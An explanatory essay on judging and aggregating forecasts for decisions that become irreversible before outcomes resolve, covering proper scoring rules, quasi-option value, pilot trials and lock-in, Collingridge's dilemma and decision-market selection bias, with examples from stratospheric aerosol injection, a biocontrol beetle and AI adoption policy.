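# Aggregating judgment on decisions that become irreversible before any outcome resolves

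## Why some decisions remove the evidence that would test them

Forecasting means stating in advance how likely an event is, usually as a probability. In expert elicitation, analysts question specialists in a structured way to express their judgment as numbers, mostly where data are scarce. People who rely on either method normally learn whom to trust by waiting for outcomes and comparing them with the judgments. Some decisions don't allow this, because someone has to make them before the outcome is visible, and making them removes the chance to learn easily or to turn back.

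Stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) would be such a decision. It means releasing reflective particles, usually sulfate, into the stratosphere to cool the planet. The first papers on reflecting sunlight date from the 1960s, but Gruener (2026) writes in *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question* that nobody can yet say whether the world could ever use SAI responsibly or should rule it out.

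Suppose that a government considering SAI asks a panel of climate scientists for the probability that ten years of injection would cut summer rainfall in South Asia by more than a tenth. The panel can draw on models and on past volcanic eruptions, which put sulfate into the stratosphere for a year or two at a time. But there has been no earlier decade of SAI, so none of its members has a track record of predicting the effects of one. Reflective's *SAI Research Roadmap*, which Gruener's article introduces, divides the research into phases and leaves the comparison of observed effects with predictions to the last phase, as cooling begins. The government may reach its point of commitment, after which it can no longer undo the decision without unacceptable losses, before it learns whether the predictions were right. If it declines to go ahead, there will be no outcome against which to check the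 panel's estimate.

### What it takes to test a forecast

A forecast becomes testable when it resolves, meaning that an observed outcome shows whether it was right. This requires a question that two strangers would settle in the same way. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) describes software that drafts such questions, with instructions to define every key term, set a date, and make sure that some source will settle the answer on that date. One example replaces a question about war between China and Taiwan with a question about whether either will fire more than ten missiles within 24 hours. The new question is clearer, but a naval blockade without missiles would no longer count as war.

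The rainfall question must also specify which months count and whose rain gauges to use. The term "cut" is difficult because it compares the rain that falls under SAI with the rain that would have fallen without it, and no gauge can measure rain that didn't fall.

Once many forecasts have resolved, an analyst can check calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if events she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) reports this check on 85 rain forecasts at the US Weather Bureau. When the forecasters had put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained only half the time, which showed that they needed to adjust their scale. But good calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. In a place where it rains on three days in ten, someone who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone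 decide which days to carry an umbrella.

Brier wanted one number that would reward both calibration and the ability to tell wet days from dry ones. He also wanted to stop forecasters from "playing the system", that is, from studying the scoring method instead of the weather and then reporting something other than what they believed. For a yes-or-no event his score comes down to

(p − outcome)²

where p is the reported probability and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. (Brier's own version adds up the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so its values are twice as large and run from 0 to 2.)

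Take a forecaster who privately believes that the chance of rain is 0.7. Her expected score weights the two possible results by that belief:

| Her report | Score if it rains | Score if it stays dry | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

The honest report does better than any other report she could make. If she reports p, her expected score is 0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p², which equals (p − 0.7)² + 0.21. The 0.21 comes from the uncertainty of the outcome, and she cannot reduce it. The squared term is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only at p = 0.7.

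Squaring the distance between report and outcome removes the forecaster's incentive to exaggerate. If the Weather Bureau charged her the plain distance instead, her expected penalty would be 0.42 for an honest report of 0.7 and only 0.30 for a false claim of certainty. A proper scoring rule is a payment formula under which a forecaster expects to do best by reporting her true probability. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, reserve the term "strictly proper" for rules under which no other report does equally well. The Brier score is strictly proper, and so is the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open scores its participants with the Brier score, and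 its rival Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

A scoring rule therefore gives the forecaster a reason to be honest today, and over many questions it shows other people how good her forecasts are. Both require an outcome to put into the formula.

### Three ways of losing the evidence

An outcome may never be observed because nobody took the option that would have produced it. A doctor who gives a patient one of two standard antibiotics sees within days whether the infection clears, and thousands of similar patients have been treated before. But she never sees how this patient would have done on the other drug. Medical researchers get around this by giving the two drugs to comparable groups and comparing average results. A government cannot do that with SAI because there is only one planet. A conditional forecast predicts an outcome on the assumption that a given action is taken, so it cannot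 be scored if nobody takes the action. The same problem affects decision markets, which compare conditional forecasts to guide a choice.

Delay is a separate problem from missing evidence. A forester choosing between two kinds of seedling can plant both in neighbouring plots, so the results of both will eventually be visible. Older plantations also give her a track record to consult, though her own harvest is sixty years away. A proper scoring rule works in principle here, since the outcome will arrive and someone could then pay the forecaster or the forecaster's heirs. But the score comes too late to help the forester decide whose advice to take, and a payment due in sixty years gives the forecaster little reason to be careful now.

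Evidence can also be missing because there are no comparable events. Suppose an investor is waiting for a country's first referendum on leaving a currency union. The vote will take place whatever he does, and he can hold his money back until the result is out the next morning. Even so, the result will teach him very little about his forecasters. Suppose one gave a vote to leave a probability of 0.7, another gave it 0.4, and 0.4 was correct. The worse forecaster would still have a 40% chance of getting the better Brier score, because that happens whenever the vote is to leave. The investor would need a run of comparable questions to tell which forecaster was better.

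Forecasts of rare disasters are especially hard to test. Suppose one expert puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1% and another puts it at 0.1%. Fifty years without one are 61% likely if the first is right and 95% likely if the second is, so they favour the lower figure by a factor of only about 1.6. The Brier score hardly helps, because a forecaster who believes the risk is 3% but reports zero worsens her expected score by only 0.0009. The logarithmic score gives an unlimited penalty for calling something impossible that then happens, but only after the disaster. If the disaster is bad enough, nobody will be left to score the forecast, and every record that survives comes from a world in which the worst did not occur. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022), a study of machine forecasting, cautions for related reasons that forecasting may be the wrong tool for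 tail risks, meaning rare and extreme outcomes. It adds that a decision-maker who hears "3%" may act as though the event will not happen.

The government considering SAI faces all three of these problems, whereas the doctor, the forester and the investor each face only one.

### Kinds and degrees of irreversibility

Missing evidence would matter less if the government could reverse its decision, but whether it can depends on what "irreversible" means. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Sunstein (2008) notes that any loss is in a sense irreversible because time runs one way, so the word needs a narrower meaning before it can guide a choice. He finds two in use. Economists mostly mean a loss of flexibility, and they call the value of keeping an option open while waiting for information quasi-option value. Environmental ethicists mean the loss of something distinctive that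 no compensation can replace.

The barrier to reversing a decision can be physical, economic or social. It is physical when nature or technology offers no way back, as with an extinct species. It is economic when a way back exists but costs too much, as with tearing out a railway to change its gauge. It is social when it lies in institutions, rights or habits. For example, a ministry that dissolves its only team of inspectors can re-establish the office by decree but still lack the people who knew how to do the work. These barriers are independent of one another, so a law that is physically trivial to repeal can still be politically permanent.

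Irreversibility also comes in degrees. Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, describes a scale that runs from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, with full irreversibility as the end point. A decision's place on it depends on how long the effects last, what revoking them costs and whether anything can substitute for what is gone. Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2025), in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, reviewed 91 scientific articles that use the concept substantively. About three quarters of them give no definition. Some use it categorically, for an end such as extinction. Others use it relative to human concerns, where the time frame makes a large difference, since a change may be irreversible over a century and reversible over ten thousand years. Irreversibility also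 depends on who is affected. Soil erosion that a national government could repair may be final for the village that farms the land. Deciding what counts as an "acceptable cost" therefore takes judgment, and two parties to one decision can place its point of commitment years apart.

SAI can be easy to reverse in one sense and hard to reverse in another. Sulfate falls out of the stratosphere within a year or two, so the effects of a single season of injection would largely disappear. A programme that had masked decades of warming would be much harder to end, because the hidden warming would return quickly once injection stopped. There is also no agreement on who would decide on SAI's use, who would control it, or on what terms, according to *Who decides?* (2026) from ARIA, the British research agency that funds work on climate cooling.

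Protocol upgrades are among the more reversible decisions. A blockchain is a ledger that many independently run computers keep in sync by following the same rules, and an upgrade changes those rules. Developers can always restore the old rules with another upgrade, but by then users have made payments and contracts under the new ones, and those are hard to undo. Developers of Ethereum, one of the largest blockchain networks, plan to activate their Glamsterdam upgrade on a public test network on 15 December 2026. As of late November, they had set no date for the main network, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum’s Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation* (2026).

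Whether a company can reverse the release of a frontier AI model, one of the most capable general-purpose systems of its day, depends on the form of release. A company that runs the model on its own machines can switch off access. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that a company gives up this control once it releases open weights, publishing the model's parameters for anyone to copy. Even when a company can withdraw access, doing so may achieve less than it seems, because open-weight models that no one can recall may soon have the same capabilities. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, cites an estimate by the UK government's AI Security Institute that the cyber capabilities of leading open-weight models trail those of the best closed models by only four to seven months.

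Delaying a decision can also remove options. For example, ice sheets keep melting while a government studies SAI. The 2022 study of machine forecasting borrows the term "delay fallacy" for the argument that no decision should be made now because more knowledge is coming. The argument fails when prevention becomes harder during the wait.

### Collingridge's dilemma

With many new technologies, whatever delays the evidence also makes it hard to turn back. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued this in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, people can still steer a technology but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

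Croy (1996) retells Collingridge's example of the car in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908, it was easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen that leaded petrol or city smog would become problems. Later generations could see the damage, but by then other technologies had grown up around the car, and changing one meant changing many. The wide use that revealed the harm also made cars hard to change. The forester's problem is milder, because she only has to wait for the answer.

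Collingridge held that prediction early in a technology's life is hopeless and that decision-makers should choose options that are easy to correct, where they would discover a mistake quickly and could remove its effects at little expense. He called such decisions corrigible. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers cite the dilemma but skip most of his remedies, which also include keeping several technical options alive, managing entrenchment and avoiding dependence on a few very large units.

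Croy objects that this advice still requires prediction. Corrigibility costs money, and somebody has to decide how much to spend on it. A designer in 1908 who could not foresee air pollution could not have estimated what monitoring it would cost. Collingridge's partial answer was that one can judge a system's flexibility by how fast it responds to correction, without knowing what will happen to it. Croy replies that response time does not show whether the mistakes will be bad enough to justify the expense, and he seems to be right. A designer who knew nothing about the consequences would have no more reason to pay for caution than to pick a design at random.

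Most technologies are partly predictable, however. Croy compares the car of 1908 with the electric car of 1990, which was also new but whose consequences were far easier to forecast because people already knew so much about cars. A panel that cannot say much about rainfall after ten years of SAI may still have grounds for estimating how long satellites would take to detect an unexpected effect, or how many months a fleet of aircraft would need to change its flight pattern. Engineers have answered similar questions before, and some of the answers would be known before anyone had to commit.

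## What waiting is worth, and what a trial is worth

Suppose a government is considering releasing a foreign beetle that eats an invasive weed. Once the beetles breed in the wild, nobody can recall them. In the first five years, they would clear pasture worth $10 million. After that, they would either keep to the weed, which would bring a further $40 million, or move on to a food crop and do $60 million of damage. The government's experts think these two outcomes are equally likely. The figures are invented, and from here on all are in millions of dollars at today's value.

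The expected value of releasing the beetles now is

10 + (0.5 × 40) − (0.5 × 60) = 0

Never releasing them is also worth 0, so comparing costs and benefits gives the government no reason to prefer either option. But it could wait five years and decide then. The value of waiting depends on what it would learn in the meantime.

### Why averages mislead

Analysts often replace an uncertain outcome with its average, which here is −10. They would then conclude that a release in five years would lose money, so the government would never make one. By this calculation, waiting is worth 0, the same as releasing now.

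Now suppose that feeding tests in quarantine will show within five years whether the beetle eats the crop. The government gives up the first 10 by waiting. But it will then release the beetles only if they are safe, so it has a 50% chance of gaining 40 and a 50% chance of gaining nothing, which makes waiting worth 20. The average of −10 doesn't reflect this because it includes the −60, which the government can refuse once it has the test results.

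The analyst's mistake was to average the outcomes first and then choose the best action. A government that expects to learn should work out the best action for each possible finding and then average the results. The order makes no difference for an immediate release, because no later choice remains. Averaging too early therefore makes waiting look less valuable without changing the apparent value of immediate release, so the bias always favours the irreversible action.

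In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) derived this result for the development of natural areas. Claude Henry published it the same year and called it the irreversibility effect. In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) restated it in a two-period model much like the beetle example. They write that a decision-maker who ignores the information to come "inevitably understates the net advantage of preservation over development".

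The result depends on the government learning from the feeding tests. If they revealed nothing, it would face the same even odds in five years and refuse a gamble worth −10, so waiting would be worth 0.

### Quasi-option value

Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, defines quasi-option value as the value of waiting when the decision-maker expects to learn, minus the value of waiting when she does not. If x is the later choice, θ the unknown fact and u the later payoff, then

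QOV = E[maxₓ u(x, θ)] − maxₓ E[u(x, θ)]

where E stands for the average over the possible values of θ. The first term is the average of the best payoffs and the second is the best of the average payoffs. For the beetles this comes to 20 − 0 = 20. It can never be negative, because a decision-maker is always free to ignore what she learns.

Waiting can be the wrong choice even when quasi-option value is positive. If the beetles cleared 35 of pasture in the first five years instead of 10, releasing them now would be worth 25, and waiting would still be worth 20. The break-even point is 30. Arrow and Fisher made the same point in their original article, in a passage Fisher and Hanemann quote: "the effect of irreversibility is to reduce the benefits". The analyst then weighs the reduced benefits against the costs as usual.

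Traeger turns this into a decision rule. The government should act now only if the net present value of acting exceeds the quasi-option value plus a "simple option value", which is the value of being able to act later even without learning anything in the meantime. In the beetle example the simple option value is zero, because a blind release in five years would lose money. If the possible crop damage were 20 instead of 60, a blind release later would be worth 10, so the simple option value would be 10 and the quasi-option value would fall from 20 to 10.

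Investors use a related figure, developed by the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck: the value of the best choice when waiting is allowed, minus the value of the best choice when it is now or never. This can differ from the quasi-option value. With a first-period benefit of 15, an immediate release is worth 5 and waiting is worth 20, so the Dixit-Pindyck value is 15 while the quasi-option value is still 20.

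It is also a mistake to add quasi-option value to a project appraisal as a separate benefit, like timber or tourism. An analysis that allows for later choices already includes it, so adding it counts it twice. Fisher and Hanemann treat it as a correction for analysts who work with averages.

There are few estimates of how large the correction is in practice. The OECD's guide to appraising public projects, *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment*, describes two studies whose results point in different directions. In a study of Costa Rican forests, uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered much less than getting the ordinary valuations right. In a survey of only 158 people about water quality at Clear Lake in Iowa, the compensation people implicitly wanted for giving up another year of learning was more than 75% of what they would pay on average for the improvements. People do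 seem to respond to the prospect of learning. In the laboratory study *Experimental evidence on the irreversibility effect*, subjects who expected more information took less irreversible positions, as Henry had predicted.

### When only action reveals the answer

A caged beetle might refuse a crop that it would eat in the field. If releasing beetles is the only way to find out whether they eat the crop, the government will learn nothing from five years of waiting, so waiting is worth 0.

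Fisher and Hanemann call this dependent learning, as opposed to independent learning, where information arrives without the project. They accept that the case for waiting doesn't apply to dependent learning, a point they credit to A. Myrick Freeman and, separately, to Miller and Lad. An oil company has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether a field off California is worth developing. But biologists can study the medicinal properties of rainforest plants without anyone clearing the forest, and Fisher and Hanemann thought most environmental questions were of this kind. SAI raises both kinds of question. Chemists can study how particles behave in a laboratory, but researchers may be unable to find out how the monsoon responds to ten years of injection until those ten years are under way.

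Economists who study the adoption of AI disagree about the best pace partly because they make different assumptions about how society learns of its harms. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a society that learns about a technology's risks over time, and find that society should adopt it gradually. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls their assumption "lab learning". He assumes instead that society discovers harm only through use, and that wider use makes discovery more likely. If society can reverse adoption, even a moderately pessimistic regulator may then want to adopt quickly to find any harm sooner.

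The beetle example shows how much Gans's conclusion depends on reversibility. If the government could recall the beetles after five years, it would collect the first 10, learn how the release had turned out, and keep the beetles only if it had gone well. An immediate release would be worth 10 + 20 = 30, compared with 0 when recall is impossible. Gans finds that some early adoption can be worthwhile even when it can't be undone, but irreversibility gives a regulator a reason to start on a smaller scale.

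### What a trial adds

A trial lets people learn from an action while it is still small enough to stop. Suppose the government can release the beetles on an island first. The island result is right 80% of the time, whether the beetles are safe or dangerous, and what they eat there is too little to matter. We can work out the value of the trial in four steps.

1. Half of all such trials will come out favourable: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5.
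2. After a favourable result the chance that the beetles are safe is 80%, so a full release is worth 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 60 = 20.
3. After an unfavourable result it is 20%, and a full release would be worth 0.2 × 40 − 0.8 × 60 = −40. The government declines and gets 0.
4. The trial is therefore worth 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0 = 10, or 10 − c if it costs c.

A trial that was always right would be worth 20 − c, so an error rate of one in five removes half the value of the information. In general, if a is the share of trials that give the right answer, a trial is worth 50a − 30 − c. At 60% accuracy, even a free trial is worth nothing. After a favourable result, a full release would only break even, so the government could do just as well by ignoring the trial.

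How much a small trial can reveal depends on the technology. Freeman assumed that any development would reveal everything, so the smallest possible trial would be enough. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, use a more general formula for a test version of an AI system. The chance of learning something from m users is (m/κ)^α, where κ is the number of users that would make learning certain and α is below 1. If α is 0.5, a test on a quarter of κ has a 50% chance of being informative, and a test on a hundredth of κ has a 10% chance. Gans's assumption is less favourable to small tests, because a quarter of full adoption would reveal an existing harm only 25% of the time.

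Ekström, Kitapbayev and colleagues (2024), in *An irreversible investment problem with a learning-by-doing feature*, study an investor who cannot take her money back and who learns faster as the project grows. They prove that she does best to invest gradually, under some conditions on how fast learning improves with scale.

Some harms appear only after a technology has been used widely and for a long time. The beetles might turn to the crop only after eating most of the weed, and a two-year trial on a small island could miss that. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for such harms in a model where a regulator and a firm learn both from scaling a technology up and from the passage of time. The firm cannot scale back down, and it may not bear all the harm it causes. They prove that a cap on how fast the firm may expand, revised as evidence comes in, gives the regulator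 the best worst-case guarantee, even if the regulator does not know how the firm learns. But the proof does not establish what the cap should be for any real technology, so a regulator would need expert judgment to set it.

### How lock-in uses up the value of a trial

The calculation for the island assumed that the government could stop after a bad result. The policy Guerreiro and colleagues recommend relies on the same assumption, because their regulator first requires a limited test and then decides whether to release or withdraw the system.

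Beetles can fly to the mainland. In most trials the obstacle to stopping is social: people have taken jobs and signed contracts, and officials have staked their reputations on success. Lock-in is the tendency of a trial to make full deployment follow whatever is learned. Let q be the probability that this happens. A full release that takes no account of the trial is worth the old average of −10, so the trial is worth

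(1 − q) × 10 + q × (−10) − c = 10 − 20q − c

The factor is 20 because lock-in loses the 10 that the trial would have been worth and also commits the government to a gamble worth −10. Even a free trial is worth nothing at q = 0.5, and above that the government would do better to drop the idea without testing it.

| Accuracy of the trial | Value if free and without lock-in | Chance of lock-in at which a free trial becomes worthless |
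|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 0% |
| 70% | 5 | 33% |
| 80% | 10 | 50% |
| 90% | 15 | 60% |
| 100% | 20 | 67% |

Better measurement cannot make up for strong lock-in. When q, the chance that nobody will act on the result, is 0.5, raising the trial's accuracy from 80% to 90% adds only 2.5 to its value. Halving q to 0.25 instead adds 5. A government with a limited budget might therefore gain more from a contract that ends automatically than from better traps and cameras.

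These numbers depend on full release having a negative expected value. If the possible crop damage were 20 instead of 60, a release that ignored the evidence would have an expected value of 10, and lock-in would waste the information without causing an expected loss.

A trial can also be worth running for reasons other than its result. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how firms adopt AI, finds that pilots make sense when they build skills that outlast the particular system. A firm with many disconnected pilots may be building such skills or failing to commit, and the number of pilots doesn't show which.

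### When better information does not favour flexibility

So far, the government has faced an all-or-nothing choice. *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) shows that the prospect of better information can never turn a decision to wait into a decision to commit when the choice is all-or-nothing. When the government can choose how much to commit, that prospect sometimes leads it to commit more now.

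One of his examples does follow the expected pattern. A planner can pave farmland for highways now or later but can never turn a highway back into a farm. The more she expects to learn before the second decision, the less she paves at first.

A consumer who will soon know more about investment returns may save either more or less today, even though money she spends is gone. She has a reason to save more because she could put the savings to better use, and a reason to spend more because better investment decisions will make her better off later. In Epstein's model, the result depends on her relative risk aversion, a standard measure of how strongly she dislikes risk in proportion to her wealth. If it is below 1 she saves more, if it is above 1 she saves less, and at exactly 1 the prospect of information makes no difference.

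In another example, a firm has to order machines before it knows the price of its product, but can hire workers after it has learned more. If workers are a poor substitute for machines, the prospect of better information can lead the firm to order more machines. The purchase is irreversible, but the extra machines let the firm expand production if the news about the price is good.

Epstein's general condition concerns the value of a little more of the first-period choice, such as one more acre left unpaved. That value depends on what the decision-maker will believe when she chooses again. If it is a convex function of those beliefs, meaning that its graph curves upwards, better information leads her to choose more. If the graph curves downwards, she chooses less, and if it is neither convex nor concave, the effect can go either way. This is because better information spreads later beliefs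 further apart, towards certainty in one direction or the other, and spreading out the inputs of a convex function raises its average. An extra unpaved acre adds nothing if the planner later wants to pave it, and beyond that point is worth more as the evidence moves in favour of farms. Its graph stays flat at zero and then rises, which makes it convex, so better information leads her to keep more farmland.

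Researchers disagree about how often the condition holds. *Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"* (2009) concludes that the preferences under which more information always favours caution seem to be a restricted class. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the effect holds more widely than economists generally recognise, though it fails when people are very reluctant to shift consumption between periods. An adviser can therefore rely on the result of Arrow, Fisher and Henry when advising on whether to release a beetle at all. When advising on how many tonnes of sulfate to inject in the first year, she has to check the condition before telling a government that expected research is a reason to inject less.

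### When delay is also hard to undo

While the government studies the beetle, the weed keeps spreading. Suppose the weed will wipe out a native plant within five years, and releasing the beetles now would prevent this. If the extinction is a loss of L, waiting for the feeding tests is worth 20 − L. If L exceeds 20, the government should release the beetles now, even though it can never recall them.

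Kolstad's *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (1996) studies this conflict for pollutants that accumulate, such as greenhouse gases. A government that expects to learn more about climate change has a reason to cut emissions now, because it may be unable to reverse the damage. It also has a reason to hold back on pollution control, because it cannot recover the cost of equipment that turns out to be unnecessary. The advice to keep options open supports both courses, so the government has to compare how large each loss would be and how hard it would be to reverse.

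A related objection is that waiting also harms people. Farmers lose their pasture during the five years of feeding tests, and patients may die because a regulator delays a useful medicine. Sunstein's remark that any loss is in a sense irreversible applies to these losses too. An online essay, *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, points out that delay often reduces the total benefit and can miss the opportunity altogether. According to the essay, delay can be better than acting now only if the later decision will be better informed or the action will have become more beneficial.

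Defenders of waiting can reply that the calculation already includes the victims. A government that waits gives up the first 10, and if the farmers lose more than that, the analyst should enter a larger number. If that number is above 30, immediate release becomes the better choice. Acting too soon also has victims, including the growers whose crops the beetles might eat.

The reply is good, but it treats a dollar lost by one person as equal to a dollar gained by another. The farmers ruined during the wait are not the growers it protects, and a government might reasonably give more weight to one group. The reply also fails when nobody uses the delay to learn anything. In the example, waiting without learning was worth nothing even before the native plant was included, so a government that postpones a decision should tell the people who bear the cost what it expects to learn by the end.

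### What a panel would have to estimate

A government with a real decision to make would have to ask its experts for more than the odds that the beetles are safe. The value of waiting depends on how fast learning will be. If s is the chance that the feeding tests will give a clear answer before the next decision, waiting is worth 20s instead of 20. The panel must also estimate the cost of delay beyond the 10 already counted, which can be called d. For a trial it needs the accuracy a and the chance of lock-in q. If the trial takes as long as the tests, the two options are worth

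- waiting: 20s − d
- trial: (1 − q)(50a − 30) − 10q − c − d

Suppose there is money for either waiting or the trial, but not both. The panel puts s at 0.4, d at 3 and the accuracy of the trial at 80%, and the trial would cost 1. Waiting is worth 5 and the trial is worth 6 − 20q, so the trial is better only if q, the chance of lock-in, is below 5%. An entomologist who thinks that chance is zero will recommend the trial, and a former minister who thinks it is 20% will recommend waiting, even if they agree completely about the beetle.

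These estimates are often easier to check than a forecast of the final outcome. Laboratories keep records of how long earlier feeding tests took, and researchers can compare past island trials with what happened on the mainland. Some of the estimates can become indicator questions, which resolve before the point of commitment. Estimating the chance of lock-in requires different experts, because someone who knows beetles may know little about why governments fail to stop a programme. A panel could begin by finding out how many earlier pilot programmes with poor results ended on time.

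## Conditional forecasts and decision markets

Before it releases the beetles, the government needs to know what will happen to the region's farms if it goes ahead and if it doesn't. It could ask a panel for two conditional forecasts or let people bet on the outcomes. A decision market is a set of conditional prediction markets, one per option, whose prices guide or determine the choice. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, proposed the idea in 1999 and later used the name "futarchy" for government by such markets.

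### How a decision market works

Suppose the government wants to know whether farm income will be higher in ten years than today. A decision market on this question would run in five steps.

1. The organiser opens one market for "release" and another for "no release". In each of them a contract pays $1 if farm income is higher in ten years, and nothing otherwise.
2. People trade. Someone who thinks that income has a 65% chance of rising after a release will buy "release" contracts at 55 cents, and her purchases push the price up. Observers can therefore read the price as a rough probability.
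3. At closing time the government compares the two prices. If "release" stands at 0.62 and "no release" at 0.50, it releases the beetles.
4. The organiser cancels every bet in the "no release" market and refunds the stakes.
5. Ten years later, the organiser pays the holders of "release" contracts if income has risen.

The refund makes the bets conditional. A trader in the "release" market gets her money back if the beetles stay in quarantine, so she only has to consider what happens if the government releases them.

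Hanson, in *Conditional Markets*, a set of slides from 2002, reaches the same result by splitting a dollar into parts. One contract pays $1 if the United States moves troops, and another pays $1 if it moves troops and a war follows. If they trade at 40 cents and 10 cents, traders put the chance of war after a troop movement at 10/40, or 25%. A similar pair of contracts gives the chance of war if the troops stay where they are. (Exchanges later listed split contracts of this kind on a disputed change to Bitcoin.)

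### Decision selection bias

Suppose traders think the beetles are equally likely to be safe or dangerous. They also know that the minister will see the results of the feeding tests before she decides, and that she will release the beetles only if the tests show they are safe. If the beetles are dangerous, she will not release them, and everyone in the "release" market gets a refund. A contract in that market that pays $1 if the beetles prove safe is therefore worth $1. A journalist who read that price as the probability that the beetles are safe would report 100%, although the traders believe it is 50%.

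Decision selection bias is the gap between what follows an action when someone happens to choose it and what the action would cause. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (June 2025), the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argued that this bias undermines the whole idea of choosing by conditional markets. The post compares it to a familiar problem in medical statistics. People with high levels of vitamin D are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels. But they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke, and randomised trials suggest that taking vitamin D lowers the risk only a little. Statisticians write P(A | B) for the chance of A when they observe B, and P(A | do(B)) for the chance of A when someone brings B about. Conditional markets estimate P(A | B), but a decision-maker needs P(A | do(B)).

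Dynomight uses a thought experiment about two coins to argue that the gap can remain even if the government is bound to follow the prices, so that no minister with private knowledge can interfere. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B is a trick coin that lands the same way every time, with a 59% chance that it always lands heads. Each coin has its own market, in which a contract pays $1 for heads. When the markets close, the organiser flips the coin with the higher price and refunds the bets on the other.

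Coin A is the better choice for anyone who wants heads and has to choose now. But a trader may do well to pay more for coin B, because someone might find out which kind of coin it is before the market closes. If it always lands tails, its price will collapse and she will get her money back. Let r be the chance that the truth comes out in time. If the organiser flips coin B whenever nothing comes out, a contract on it is worth

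0.59 / (0.59 + 0.41 × (1 − r))

The denominator leaves out the cases in which the trader gets a refund. The contract is worth 74 cents when r is 0.5 and a dollar when r is 1. Coin B's price is higher than coin A's once r exceeds about 0.04.

### Bailey's experiment

Bolton Bailey, a user of the play-money betting site Manifold, turned the thought experiment into an actual market in 2025. He kept the two coins and told traders that they would learn the nature of coin B 24 hours before the market closed, which sets r at 1. The site's newsletter reports in *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* that coin B soon rose to 90%. Another user opened derivative markets on both coins to try to correct the price, but the gap remained.

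The newsletter calls the set-up artificial because real traders rarely know the exact odds or when the truth will come out. But the known odds only make the bias easy to measure, and governments often do know when news will arrive, as when a feeding test has an end date. The bias therefore tends to be large when quasi-option value is high.

Even so, Bailey's market was never likely to lead to a wrong choice, because by closing time everyone would know whether coin B always landed heads, and its price would have moved close to 1 or 0. The experiment confirmed Dynomight's prediction about the early prices, but it could not show that a decision-maker who waited for the final prices would choose wrongly.

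Dynomight then described a variant in which the market can lead the organiser to flip the worse coin. Each day the organiser draws a number from 1 to 30, closes the market on a 1 and reveals the nature of coin B on a 2. The close and the reveal are equally likely to come first, so the formula gives coin B a price of 0.74. If the market closes first, the organiser flips coin B, which has a 59% chance of heads, instead of coin A, which has a 60% chance. This mistake lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point, but if coin A landed heads 70% of the time, coin B would still have the higher price and the mistake would lower the chance by eleven points.

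### Whether better timing removes the bias

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that the prices in both cases are badly biased. He attributes the bias to decisions made using information that appeared after traders set the price. To prevent this, he proposes letting people with access to the decision-maker's information trade, so that the price already reflects what they know. He also proposes that the decision-maker announce the moment of decision just beforehand, so that traders needn't fear a choice based on later news.

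If nobody knows when the best moment will come, Hanson would add an option to wait. Suppose we are certain to learn tomorrow whether coin B always lands heads. A market on flipping coin A now would be priced at 0.60, and one on flipping coin B now at 0.59. If we wait, we will flip coin B if it always lands heads and coin A otherwise, so a market on waiting would be priced at 0.59 + 0.41 × 0.60, or about 0.84. Waiting, the right option, would then have the highest price, and the 0.24 difference between its price and coin A's is the quasi-option value.

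In another post, *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson constructs a case in which the bias makes a company keep a chief executive it should dismiss. He then varies the correlation between the two possible share prices and concludes that such reversals are rare.

A reply to Hanson, *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, argues that the bias survives even when prices alone settle the choice. Suppose someone proposes a half-billion-dollar bronze bull in Times Square that would do slightly more harm than good. If traders believe that a market would approve such a luxury only when the economy is strong, they will treat approval as a sign of prosperity and pay more for contracts conditional on it, so the statue may get built. The belief sustains itself because a trader who priced only the statue's real effects would lose money.

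This argument holds only if traders are unsure how the final prices will compare. Someone who trades in the last second and can see both prices already knows the decision, so she learns nothing new about the economy from it. A commenter under Dynomight's post makes a related point about the coins. A trader may bid above her own estimate in the hope that others will learn more, but she can't rely on their knowledge if her own bid puts the coin in first place. The commenter infers that the prices of unlikely options are unreliable, though the option with the highest price may still be the best. Dynomight answers that nobody has stated the assumptions under which this would be guaranteed, and the variant with the random closing time shows that it isn't true in general.

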